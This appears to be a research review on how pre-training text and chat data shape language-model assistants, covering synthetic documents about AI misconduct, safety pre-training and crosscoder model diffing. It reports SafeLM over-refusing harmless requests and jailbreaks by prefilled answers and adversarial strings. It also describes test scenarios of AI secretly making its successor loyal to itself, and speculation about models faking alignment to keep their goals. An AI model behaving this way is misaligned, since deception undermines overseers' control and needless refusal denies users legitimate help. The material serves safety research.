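To test whether pre-training text shapes an assistant's behaviour, researchers have to pre-train several models that differ only in that text. Tice and colleagues did this with 6.9-billion-parameter models, varying only the text about AI. Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and another 50 billion tokens in mid-training.

The researchers trained one model on the ordinary corpus. For another, they removed documents that mentioned AI developers, language models or fictional machines such as HAL 9000, and documents that combined a mention of an intelligent machine with a negative word. This filter removed 9.3% of the pre-training text, including much that was harmless, and they replaced it with repeats of other documents. They trained the remaining two models on the ordinary corpus plus about 1% of synthetic text, 5.5 billion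 tokens for each model. These synthetic documents, in the style of news articles, lectures, research papers and stories, describe an AI that faces a high-stakes choice. The AI chooses well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

Each test question presents a scenario and two actions. In one scenario, an AI that is designing its successor can give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The misalignment rate is the share of questions on which the model picks the bad action. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote all 4,174 questions. For 2,671 of them, the synthetic documents describe similar scenarios, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions, drawn from a textbook, have no matching documents.

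All four models then went through the same SFT, on Olmo 3's chat data, and the same DPO. The researchers did not mask the user's turns, so their SFT used the pre-training loss unchanged. These are the misalignment rates on the questions with matching documents:

| Text about AI in pre-training | Base model | After SFT and DPO | Same, with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
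| Ordinary | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Mostly removed | 30.9% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |

The documents about well-behaved AI lowered the base model's rate by 35.5 points. After post-training the gap was 21.7 points, or 24.2 with the prompt, so roughly three fifths to two thirds of the effect remained. On the textbook questions the gap was 33.7 points before post-training and 19.6 after it, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular scenarios. Removing text about AI had a smaller effect, and less than half of that effect remained after post-training.

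The results for badly behaved AI do not fit a simple account in which early lessons persist. Those documents raised the base model's rate by 6 points, but after post-training the same model scored 8 points below the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. When they added similar documents only near the end of base training, the rate stayed high:

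| When the synthetic text came | Synthetic tokens | Well-behaved AI: base, then post-trained | Badly behaved AI: base, then post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2%, 13.2% | 50.8%, 26.9% |
| Mid-training only | 0.5 billion | 6.0%, 24.2% | 67.2%, 44.6% |
| In an extra billion tokens at the end | 0.5 billion | 0.9%, 15.2% | 73.5%, 45.7% |

For documents about well-behaved AI, adding an extra billion tokens at the end of training worked nearly as well as spreading the documents throughout, with an eleventh of the synthetic text. That synthetic text came to half a billion tokens, fewer than Olmo 3's Instruct SFT set contains. The result supports teaching with descriptions of an assistant, as in the Pangolin experiment, more than it supports starting early.

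Some of the bad choices behind the ordinary model's 44.7% may reflect a poor grasp of the questions rather than an expectation that AI systems behave badly. Guessing would give 50%, and so would always choosing the first option, because the researchers asked each question in both orders. They report that the model with the ordinary corpus had the strongest bias towards one answer position.

A larger gap in the evidence is that none of these models was taught the same material in the form of chat data. Olmo 3's safety examples mostly concern toxic or dangerous requests from users, whereas the test concerns AI systems that deceive people or seek power. The main comparison is therefore between a model trained on millions of documents written about the test's subject and an ordinary model trained on none of them. Olmo 3 7B, a more capable model of about the same size, had a rate of 15.2% after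 its own training, so it is unclear how much the documents would add to a stronger model. Tice and colleagues also trained each version only once and used no reinforcement learning.

The training had a fairly narrow effect. Adding public-domain novels rewritten to include a loyal AI companion worked much less well than adding documents about high-stakes choices, perhaps because most of a novel is about something else. The high-stakes documents hardly changed the base models' scores on a test of the five main personality traits, and they did not protect against emergent misalignment. After fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all four models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, and the one trained on text about well-behaved AI recommended "absolute censorship" as a way to govern the world.

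### Refusals in the pre-training corpus

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) came closer to moving chat data itself into pre-training with SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model described in *Safety Pretraining*. They scored web pages for harmfulness and had a language model rewrite the unsafe ones to explain the danger. They turned the most harmful pages into dialogues in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant declines and explains why. They often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with names or occupations so that the model would not associate refusals with one speaker. They also recast these dialogues as articles about ethics.

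After SFT that included refusals, models with and without this pre-training complied with almost no harmful requests. They began to differ when the researchers fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of harmless mathematics problems. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests as the researchers added each kind of text to the pre-training corpus.

| Pre-training text | Harmful requests answered |
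|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten unsafe pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus articles about ethics | 20.0% |

On its own, removing unsafe pages made the model slightly worse. Maini and colleagues think the model had seen too little harmful material to learn how to respond to it. The refusal dialogues lowered the rate by 8.5 points, which is direct evidence that conversation-style examples in pre-training can have a lasting effect.

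The full method also scatters a warning tag through unsafe text, so that a search procedure can steer the model away from continuations that make the tag likely. The rate after mathematics fine-tuning was about 8% with tags in pre-training and about 30% with tags only in SFT. The tagged pre-training apparently also included the rewritten pages, refusals and articles, which the other model lacked, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of teaching the same thing earlier. Those additions had already lowered the rate to 20%, so the timing of the tags can explain only part of the difference.

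Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested timing more directly in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They introduced the same kinds of text after 0%, 20% or 60% of pre-training, or never, and used only safe web text until then. With ordinary text generation, the base models given this text from 20% or 60% onward were the safest, and the one never given it was the least safe. With the tag-based search, starting at the beginning worked best. A later start also meant less safety text in total, so the experiment doesn't fully separate timing from amount, but the results don't support a rule that earlier is always better.

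### Training a model to check its own text

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that making the corpus safe is not enough, because a model can work out harmful answers from harmless facts. They trained small models on text about an invented world of drugs and effects. They counted a statement such as "drug B leads to heart failure" as safe, since patients need to know about side effects. They counted it as harmful to name a drug when asked for something that causes heart failure. Even when they removed every statement that went from a harmful effect to a drug from the training text, the model gave harmful answers to 30.6% of such requests if the researchers wrote the first word or tag of its reply. Removing all mention of harmful effects nearly eliminated these answers, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73% to 54%.

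The alternative method keeps the original web text and adds safety reflections. It splits each document into passages of up to about 100 words. A small classifier labels each passage "Safe", or "Unsafe" with the type of harm, and the method inserts the label directly after the passage. An unsafe label is followed by the marker that normally ends a document, and then by the remaining passages. A model that learns to predict this text learns to label what it has just written, and to stop if the label is "Unsafe". In a second version, each label comes with a short hint about what the next passage will contain.

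Li and colleagues trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens in this way. Before any SFT, the ordinary base model gave harmful completions to 9.89% of test prompts, the model with reflections to 2.92%, and the version with hints to 1.01%. These figures show that pre-training can establish a safety behaviour without chat data.

Whether the behaviour lasts depends on the chat data that follows. The researchers put reflections in pre-training, in the SFT responses, in both or in neither. They then attacked the models either by writing the first 20 characters of a harmful answer and letting the model continue, or by running an automated search for strings that stop the model from refusing. The table shows how often the models complied.

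| Where the reflections were | Answer begun by the attacker | Automated search (AdvBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64.2% | 35.7% |
| Pre-training only | 65.5% | 60.2% |
| SFT only | 17.7% | 7.4% |
| Both | 7.5% | 1.6% |

In this experiment, reflections in pre-training gave no protection when followed by ordinary SFT. Li and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the model's two kinds of training text. SFT with reflections accounted for most of the improvement, and including reflections in pre-training as well cut the remaining failures by more than half.

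Fine-tuning also did little to make the combined model comply with harmful requests, provided that the developer kept some control. Li and colleagues mixed about 30 of the original SFT examples into the attacker's data and added to the chat template the marker that opens a reflection. With both measures, harmful compliance was 0% after fine-tuning on mathematics and 7% after fine-tuning on harmful answers, compared with 20.75% and 79.5% without them. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave the measures out.

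The same study found that SafeLM refuses too much. SafeLM gave helpful responses to 88.7% of 300 ordinary requests, compared with 93.7% for a model without special pre-training and 96.0% for the model with reflections. It declined to write a travel plan for Japan in Shakespearean style, partly on the ground that the style was culturally inappropriate, and also declined to write an advertisement for nappies. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow checkable instructions, SafeLM scored 13%, compared with 27% for the model without special pre-training. Li and colleagues attribute the low score to severe over-refusal.

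Maini and colleagues had found no such over-refusal on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects, although their introduction mentions a modest amount. Li and colleagues used different requests, and their comparison can't show that SafeLM's pre-training is responsible, because SafeLM had different SFT data from their own models. Sam and colleagues gave all their models the same SFT and found that those trained on safety text earlier complied with more harmless requests. The released SafeLM does over-refuse, but its SFT may be the cause.

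### Early teaching or chat data

The best argument for teaching assistant behaviour during pre-training is that it gives post-training a better starting point. Results from Tice and colleagues' models support this, as do results from the models with reflections in both phases. Tice and colleagues also give a more speculative reason, which they did not test. A capable model that acquired bad goals early in post-training might pretend to accept its later training in order to keep those goals, and a model that starts closer to the intended values would be less likely to do so.

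Persistence is a limited argument for teaching assistant behaviour during pre-training. The effects Tice and colleagues found survived another 728 million tokens of fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions and Python code, but emergent misalignment overrode them. Ordinary SFT also removed the benefit of the reflections. SafeLM held up well after mathematics fine-tuning in its developers' tests, but when Li and colleagues wrote the start of its answer, it complied with 60.9% of harmful requests, almost as often as the ordinary model. Persistence is also a drawback when a model learns the wrong behaviour, as happened with the late documents about badly behaved AI.

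Changing chat data takes much less compute than changing pre-training data. Each of Tice and colleagues' models, which are small by current standards, took about 20,000 GPU-hours from start to finish, or roughly $35,000. A DPO run took five hours on six GPUs. Li and colleagues needed about 3,200 GPU-hours to label 100 billion tokens with their system. At that rate, labelling Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion pre-training tokens would take about 190,000 GPU-hours, and labelling its 3.4 billion Instruct SFT tokens about 110. If a model refuses too much, its developers can adjust the SFT examples and train again from the base model, whereas a change at the start of pre-training means repeating everything that follows.

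Chat data is also more precise, because each example specifies a response to a particular request. A document about an AI's good conduct leaves the model to infer how to act, and the results can be unexpected. In one case, documents about bad conduct led to a better post-trained model. Early text can also have side effects on abilities. Across seven tests, Tice and colleagues' models with documents about well-behaved AI scored 2 to 4 points lower on average than the ordinary one. In the version with documents throughout, the score on a set of easy science questions fell from 85% to 74%, although some of this may be chance because each version was trained only once.

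Adding text late in base training takes much less compute than pre-training a new model, because a developer can take an existing base model, train it on another billion tokens and then apply the usual SFT. This is probably the most practical way to teach assistant behaviour early, but it is also the most similar to post-training.

### Why a recent base model is a poor control

If a base model has already seen instruction data, as Olmo 3's had, comparing it with the chat model will underestimate what such data can teach. Qwen2's developers say its base models had seen some, and for almost any other base model released after 2022, this is unknown. So when a base model answers questions or represents something like an assistant, this does not show that ordinary human writing was enough to teach it to do so.

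An older model is a safer but still imperfect choice, because the web has always contained questions with answers, and public instruction datasets such as FLAN date from 2021. Using a checkpoint from before mid-training, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues did, doesn't remove the chatbot answers in the web crawl or the influence of any quality filter trained on chat data.

Base models with the same architecture and number of parameters can also behave very differently. Maini and colleagues' ordinary base model and Li and colleagues' both have 1.7 billion parameters, but on the same collection of prompts the first gave harmful completions to 44% and the second to 9.89%. The models were trained on different text and different amounts of it, and the two teams may have judged the completions differently. Any result for a base model should therefore come with a description of the training corpus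 and the test.

The cleanest design is to pre-train models that differ only in the text under study, but these models still share the rest of their training data. Tice and colleagues put a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions and answers into the mid-training of all their models to teach them the format of the test. Their comparison isolates the effect of text about AI, but it cannot show how a model would behave if it had never been trained on questions and answers. Most published base models have no version without such training.

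## Whether chat data creates new internal features

Chat training could create directions in a model's activations for things the base model did not represent, or it could make existing directions active in new situations. The superficial alignment hypothesis and the persona selection model both suggest that the second should be far more common. To test this, researchers run a base model and its chat version on the same text and compare their activations. In this comparison, anything the base model learned from instruction data during pre-training counts as existing.

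### Dictionaries from base models

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

activation ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + constant.

Each direction d is a feature, and the non-negative number f in front of it measures how active the feature is. Training adjusts the directions to reproduce the activations closely while keeping nearly all the f's at 0. Many of the resulting features match something recognisable, such as Python code. Wang and colleagues used this kind of tool to find the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o.

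An autoencoder learns its dictionary from one model's activations. If chat training created many new directions, a dictionary from the base model should describe the chat model badly. Interpretability researchers tested this in 2024 on Mistral-7B and found that the base dictionary mostly described the chat model well. When they replaced the chat model's activations at a middle layer with reconstructions from the base dictionary, its loss on ordinary text rose from 1.70 to 1.80. A dictionary trained on the chat model itself gave 1.78. These figures exclude unusually large activations, which the base dictionary failed to reconstruct. They occur on less than 1% of tokens, mostly at special positions such as the start of a text. The base dictionary also failed to transfer in the first version of Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much in fine-tuning.

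Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, repeated the test at three depths in six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They measured the share of the variation in the activations that the dictionary left unexplained. Moving from web text to chat text while keeping the base model raised this share by about 5%. Switching to the chat model added another 2–3%, so the change of text had a larger effect than the change of model. Dictionaries trained on the chat models did about 9% better than the transferred ones. In the Qwen2.5 models, the transfer barely raised the unexplained share, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's base training.

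Good reconstruction does not rule out new features, because the measure averages over all tokens. A feature that is active only when someone asks for a bomb recipe would hardly affect it. Galichin and colleagues therefore looked at the tokens where the two models differ most. They fed both models the same web text and kept the tokens whose activations in the two models had a cosine similarity below 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. This left 13–17% of tokens, depending on layer depth.

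At these tokens, the base dictionary's reconstruction error was only 0.3 to 0.7 times the difference between the two models' activations, so the dictionary captured a good part of what was distinctive about the chat model. It did so by using different features for the two models. The overlap between the two sets of active features (the number in both sets divided by the number in either) was 0.1 to 0.5, which means the models shared between 18 and 67 of the 100 features used in each reconstruction.

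Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift and conclude that fine-tuning recombines existing concepts instead of learning new ones. The low overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because a dictionary of 65,536 features probably contains many near-synonyms, and a small shift in an activation can replace one with another. A dictionary built from the base model also has no feature for a concept that only the chat model has, so it can at best approximate that concept with old features. Finding such a concept requires a dictionary trained on both models.

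### One dictionary for two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a tool that can do this, the crosscoder. It reads the base model's and the chat model's activations for the same token and computes a single list of feature activities from the two together. It then reconstructs both activations from that list, using a separate direction for each model:

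base activation ≈ Σ f_j × d_j(base) + constant

chat activation ≈ Σ f_j × d_j(chat) + constant.

Feature j therefore has the same activity f_j in both models, but its direction can differ in angle and in length. If the feature is useless for reconstructing the base model's activations, its base direction should shrink towards zero. The relative norm difference measures this. With |d| for the length, or norm, of a direction, it is

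½ × (1 + (|d_chat| − |d_base|) / max(|d_chat|, |d_base|)).

Suppose a feature's chat direction has length 2.0 and its base direction has length 0.2. Its score is ½ × (1 + 1.8/2.0) = 0.95, where 1.8 is the difference between the two lengths. Equal lengths give 0.5, and a feature with no chat direction scores 0. Researchers usually call a feature "chat-only" at 0.9 or above, "shared" between 0.4 and 0.6, and "base-only" at 0.1 or below, so this one is chat-only. The term is slightly loose, because a chat-only feature can still have a base direction up to a fifth as long as its chat direction.

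When researchers first plotted this number for all the features of a crosscoder, they saw three peaks, near 0, 0.5 and 1. The features in the peak near 1 seemed to be concepts that fine-tuning had added.

Early evidence suggested that this reading was too simple. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues compared a small model resembling Claude 3 Sonnet with a version fine-tuned to be helpful. Features exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared features, and many were each active in unrelated contexts. The base model also had nearly as many exclusive features as the fine-tuned one, although it should have had few if exclusive features were simply additions. In both models, some of the exclusive features concerned chatbot behaviour.

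Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attributed the high activity of exclusive features to the dictionary's limited size. A shared feature improves the reconstruction of both models and an exclusive one improves only one, so an exclusive feature has to be active on a wider range of inputs to be as useful. They reserved about 10,000 of the 250,000 features for what the models have in common and penalised these less for being active. Most of the remaining exclusive features then had one recognisable meaning, usually related to tool use or chatbot behaviour. The symmetry between the two models remained. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest that the base model may already have a feature for an assistant that refuses, and that a version that also incorporates the user's request could then appear as a separate feature in the fine-tuned model.

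### Why the first counts were too high

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the crosscoder's own training loss can produce chat-only features that are not specific to the chat model. The loss has two parts, the squared reconstruction errors and a penalty that keeps most features inactive:

loss = base error + chat error + μ Σ f_j × (|d_j(base)| + |d_j(chat)|),

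where μ sets how heavily the penalty counts.

The penalty can set a concept's base direction to zero even when the base model represents that concept, an effect Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 2.0 in the chat model's activations and 0.4 in the base model's, and μ is 1 (the numbers are invented). For the base model, representing the concept in full adds a penalty of 0.4, while leaving it out adds an error of only 0.4² = 0.16. Any strength in between gives a higher total than 0.16, so training sets the base direction to zero. For the chat model, leaving the concept out would add an error of 4, so training keeps that direction at a strength of 1.5. The relative norm difference is therefore 1, although the base model represents the concept at a fifth of the chat model's strength.

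The other error, latent decoupling, occurs when the crosscoder uses two features for one concept. If both models represent a concept in the same way, the crosscoder can use a single shared feature, with a penalty of f × (|d_base| + |d_chat|), or a base-only feature and a chat-only feature that are active together, with penalties of f × |d_base| and f × |d_chat|. Both options give the same total penalty and the same reconstruction, so the loss does not favour the shared feature. In their crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a chat-only feature and a base-only feature pointed in almost the same direction.

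To detect both errors, they measured how well the chat direction of each supposedly chat-only feature describes the base model's activations. They scaled the direction by the feature's activity and found the multiple β of the result that best fits the base model's activations. They then did the same for the chat model and divided the base model's β by the chat model's. For example, if a feature is active on 100 tokens, and its concept is present at full strength on all 100 in the chat model and on 30 in the base model, the ratio is about 0.3. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally.

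They then applied the test separately to the part of the base activation that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses. After complete shrinkage, the concept appears in the missed part, because no base direction accounts for it. After latent decoupling, it appears in the reconstructed part, because other features supply it.

### A new count

The remedy was BatchTopK, a different way of limiting how many features are active. It replaces the penalty with a fixed limit, here an average of 100 active features per token, and keeps the features with the largest contributions across a batch of text. Removing the penalty on length removes the pressure to shrink a weak base direction to zero. Using two features to describe one concept now counts twice toward the limit, which favors a single shared feature.

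Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder, each with 73,728 features, on the activations of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version at layer 13 of 26, using web text and chat logs. They also compared two Llama models with their chat versions, and two already post-trained models with versions fine-tuned further for medicine or reasoning. The table shows how many features each method classed as exclusive to the fine-tuned model, and the share it classed wrongly because the other model also had them (a ratio above 0.6).

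| Fine-tuned model | With penalty | False | With BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, medical | 246 | 96% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98% | 0 | – |

In Gemma 2 2B, chat-only features fell from 3,176 under the penalty to 134, or about 0.2% of the dictionary, and 62,373 features were shared. Base-only features fell from 1,437 to 5, so the two models also looked much less symmetric.

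The figure of 134 depends on the cut-off of 0.9 for the relative norm difference. When Minder and colleagues counted by ratio instead, the BatchTopK crosscoder had 301 features below 0.2 and 979 below 0.4, compared with 13 and 201 for the crosscoder with the penalty. The BatchTopK crosscoder thus found fewer candidates but more genuine ones. Features range from shared to chat-specific with no natural boundary. The zero for the medical model also depends on the cut-off, since 13 of its features had ratios below 0.2.

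BatchTopK could in principle err in the other direction, by favouring shared features. Both models share one budget, so a feature that improves the reconstruction by 0.6 in each model is selected over one that improves it by 1.0 in a single model. Minder and colleagues tried a variant that gives each model its own budget. It produced more chat-only features, but the additional ones showed latent decoupling, and the number of genuine chat-only features did not rise.

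### How much of the gap these features close

A feature can be specific to the chat model and still have no effect on what it writes. To measure the effect, Minder and colleagues built a hybrid of the two models. They took the base model's activation at layer 13, added the chat directions of a chosen set of features, each multiplied by its activity, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then compared the hybrid's next-token probabilities with the chat model's by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

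KL = Σ p(hybrid) × log(p(hybrid) / p(chat)), with the sum over all possible next tokens.

This is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are the same. With no features added, it measures the gap to be closed. The test used 512 conversations with responses written by the chat model.

Adding all the features of the BatchTopK crosscoder closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over the second to tenth tokens. To find which features contributed most, the researchers took the 3,176 with the highest relative norm difference, the same number that the older method had classified as chat-only. The more chat-specific half closed 50% of the gap at the start of responses, and the other half closed 6%. In the older crosscoder, the features with the highest relative norm difference did no better than those ranked lower.

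The 50% figure is for about 1,600 features, not just the 134 that count as chat-only. The hybrid also runs the chat model's later layers, so the gap covers only the differences that have reached the activations by layer 13. Over full responses, the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it reconstructed. The features capture the beginning of a response much better than the rest. The difference is concentrated at the beginning, where the gap was more than three times the average over full responses. Lin and colleagues also found this concentration by comparing tokens.

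### What the features respond to

Minder and colleagues examined chat-only features of Gemma 2 2B. They read texts that activated each feature, from the weakest activations to the strongest, then guessed the feature's meaning and tested the guess on prompts they wrote. They describe a selection of the clearest cases.

- False information. Two features are active when the user states something untrue, one of them mostly at the template tokens that follow the message.
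- Personal questions. One feature has an activity of 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?". It is strongest on questions about Gemma itself.
- Missing knowledge. Another is active when a user asks for the current price of gold or yesterday's baseball result, and inactive when the user asks what determines the price of gold.
- The form of the answer. Separate features are active on requests for a summary, a rewrite or a detailed reply. The last has an activity of 82 for a detailed apple cake recipe, 20 for a "super short" one and 0 for a recipe in one sentence.

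Several features relate to refusal, but they are active in different situations. One is active on a question about building a bomb and another on an insult to French people, but neither is active on both. A third is active on both and on other sensitive questions, and a fourth becomes active only after the model has refused. The researchers added the first two, one at a time, to the activations for "How do I make cheese?". With the first, the model said it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home and mentioned safety precautions. With the second, at five times its usual maximum activity, the model warned about harmful stereotypes. In both cases it then explained how to make cheese. The differences between these features fit poorly with the idea that refusal depends on a single direction.

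These features represent what kind of request the user has made and what kind of reply it calls for. Hardly any represent facts about the world, which fits the claim that chat data mostly teaches a model how to use what it knows. But the features cover more than format, because noticing that a user's premise is false, or that a question needs information the model doesn't have, takes some understanding of the content. The feature for personal questions is what one would expect if the model had learned to treat "you" as a particular character, as the persona selection model holds.

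### Template positions

About 40% of the chat-only features in Gemma 2 2B are active mainly on template tokens. Attention lets the network draw on earlier tokens, so the template tokens between the user's message and the reply are a convenient place to gather relevant information about the request.

Minder and colleagues tested how much the template tokens matter by using the chat model's full activations at those tokens and the base model's everywhere else. This hybrid came as close to the chat model as the one with the more chat-specific half of the features, or slightly closer. The activations at these few tokens therefore account for about half of the early difference between the models.

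One reason may be that the base model's activations on the special tokens are poor because it seldom or never saw them in training. This would have little to do with chat behaviour. In the Llama versions of the experiment, the researchers had to replace several template tokens with ordinary symbols to avoid very different starting values in the two models, which suggests this may be a factor. In an independent crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B trained without the chat template, 1.6% of features were classed as chat-only, compared with 4.3% in the comparable crosscoder with the template, but the crosscoder without the template was also smaller.

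Evidence from a different method suggests that the positions matter, though special tokens may not be the only reason. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked models whether German texts came from a person or an AI, and found that SFT changed their answers in two model families with a published checkpoint for each training stage. To locate the change, he copied activations from one checkpoint into the other. From the middle layers on, the change carried over when he copied activations at the positions after the text, but not at the text itself. Those later positions include the question as well as the template tokens. He also joined the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of the other, and traced the responsible weights to the early layers. A change seen in a middle layer can therefore result from training that altered earlier layers.

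Laubrock also cites a 2026 study by Loos and Eberle, who swapped stored internal states between fine-tuned and base models. Fine-tuned behaviour transferred mainly with the states at system-prompt and template positions.

Post-training also has effects outside the template tokens. In Laubrock's other task, judging whether negated statements are true, post-training improved the answers of several base models. He traced this improvement in four models. In all four, activations at the statement itself contributed to it below the middle layers, strongly in one model.

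### Existing directions that grow stronger

Comparing two finished models can miss gradual change, but Olmo 3's published checkpoints let researchers follow one direction in the model's activations from stage to stage. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) followed a direction for the difference between being tested and being in ordinary use. They took 16 pairs of prompts from Hua et al. (2025) that differ in whether the model is supposedly talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences in activation at the last token to get a probe direction, rather than an autoencoder feature. They then checked whether this direction separated real users' requests in WildChat from questions in MASK, a test of honesty.

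The direction already separated the two kinds of prompt in the base versions of Olmo 3 7B and 32B. The separation improved significantly after SFT and changed little after that. The directions from the three post-trained checkpoints were almost identical, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998. Their similarity to the base model's direction was 0.72 for 7B and 0.83 for 32B. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to 0, so SFT seems to have strengthened and rotated an existing direction rather than created a new one. Adding the direction to the activations affected the model's output more with each training stage, including the stages after SFT.

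It is less certain exactly what grew stronger, because WildChat requests and MASK questions differ in style and subject as well as in whether they belong to a test. Olmo 3's Instruct data includes WildChat, and if the checkpoints in this study were trained on similar data, they may have become better at recognising that kind of request. Instruction-style text in mid-training may also have contributed to the base model's version of the direction. Heidari and colleagues report that the probe did worse than chance at several layers, particularly in the Olmo models, so the result depends on choosing a good layer.

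Wang and colleagues' "toxic persona" feature is a similar case, since it too existed before the fine-tuning that strengthened it.

### What "new" can mean

The test can count a feature as chat-specific even when the base model already has it. In the example of the feature active on 100 tokens, the base model might have the same direction but use it only on other texts. It might represent a refusal while processing a story in which someone refuses, but not at the end of a dangerous request, before anyone has answered. The base model would then not use the direction on any of the 100 tokens, so the ratio would be 0 and the feature would count as chat-specific. Minder and colleagues name this as a significant limitation, because the crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept learned in chat training from an existing one that has become active in new places.

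Their 109 pairs of matching features suggest that such cases occur. In about 60% of the pairs, the base-only and chat-only features pointed in nearly the same direction but were active mostly in different contexts. The drift that Galichin and colleagues describe as old features in new contexts may therefore be partly the same phenomenon as the chat-only features that Minder and colleagues describe as new.

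*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) proposes a stricter design that reserves some features for each model and fixes their direction in the other model at exactly zero. The reserved features can then represent differences that training might otherwise force into shared features. But because the design sets the zero, showing that the other model lacks a reserved feature's concept requires a separate test.

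A better test of whether a chat-specific direction is new would be to look for it in the base model on a wide range of text, not just where the chat model uses it. If the direction did not appear in any of that text, chat training would have created it. If it appeared in stories, forum posts or transcripts, chat training would have attached an existing concept to a new trigger. That change could still matter a great deal to a user, since a model that recognises a false premise only in fiction will not correct one in a question.

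All the feature descriptions and the tests with hybrids come from one layer of a model with 2 billion parameters. The counts for the Llama models also come from middle layers, and the largest of those models has 8 billion parameters. A concept missing from the base model at layer 13 could still appear at layer 20, and larger models may have more room both for concepts learned in pre-training and for new ones.

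## Whether chat data changes what a model represents or how it answers

A chat model can answer a question better than its base model for two reasons. Its activations may contain information that the base model's activations lack, or both models may have the information but only the chat model uses it to answer. Researchers call the step from activations to answer the readout. If the superficial alignment hypothesis is right, chat data should mostly change the readout. To test this, researchers compare what a probe can recover from the activations with the model's answers. They also copy activations from one checkpoint into another and see whether the answer changes.

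### Facts, truth and confidence

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with their instruct versions and with versions post-trained only with SFT. They used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They ran a model on the false statement, replaced its activation at one layer and one token with the activation from the true statement, and measured how much the odds of the answer "TRUE" rose. They repeated this for every layer and token to locate the information that determines the answer. The odds rose most when they replaced activations at the city, the country or the last token.

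Post-training hardly changed these maps. Across seven sets of statements, the correlation between the base and post-trained maps was 0.979 to 0.998 for Llama and 0.97 to 0.999 for Mistral, except for one Mistral correlation of −0.08. In that case, the SFT model gave "TRUE" an average probability of 78% on false statements, so the method had nothing to locate. The correlations were just as high for facts taken from the SFT data.

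The method makes the maps look somewhat more alike than they are. Du and colleagues set the lower half of each map's range to zero, so the maps automatically agree wherever the replacement had little effect. Even so, the maps differed by up to 0.5 at individual positions, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also show where a fact becomes active while the model processes a prompt, which is not quite the same as where the weights store it.

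When the researchers copied activations from a base model into its post-trained version, the answer almost always changed as expected. Copying in the other direction often failed. They conclude that post-training keeps the base model's representations of facts and develops new ones. The failures don't show that the post-trained model stores more facts, because the base model could also fail to use a fact it already stores if post-training changed how that fact is represented.

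The direction for truth also changed little. It is the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones, and it was computed from five sets of statements and tested on a sixth. The direction from base Llama classified the instruct model's activations with accuracy within 4 points of the instruct model's own direction, and did better on three of the six sets. Adding the base direction to the instruct model's activations also switched its answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as well as adding its own direction, producing 66–90% of the largest possible shift compared with 62–88%. The direction for refusal, however, differed between base and post-trained models.

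Post-trained models also differ from base models in confidence, the probability they give to the token they choose. One possible explanation is a small group of "entropy neurons" in the last layers, which make all the token scores more or less extreme without changing their order. Du and colleagues identified the ten clearest examples in each model and compared them across five pairs of base and post-trained models. In each pair, eight to ten of the neurons were the same and had nearly identical weights, so Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence. However, they compared the neurons' output weights and not their activity, and a neuron with unchanged weights could still be more active in a chat model.

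### Judging who wrote a text

If base and post-trained models represent facts and truth in much the same way, differences in their answers must often come from how they turn those representations into answers. Laubrock tested this with a task that models do badly, judging whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. He used six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions: two sizes of Gemma 3, Qwen3 8B, OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B.

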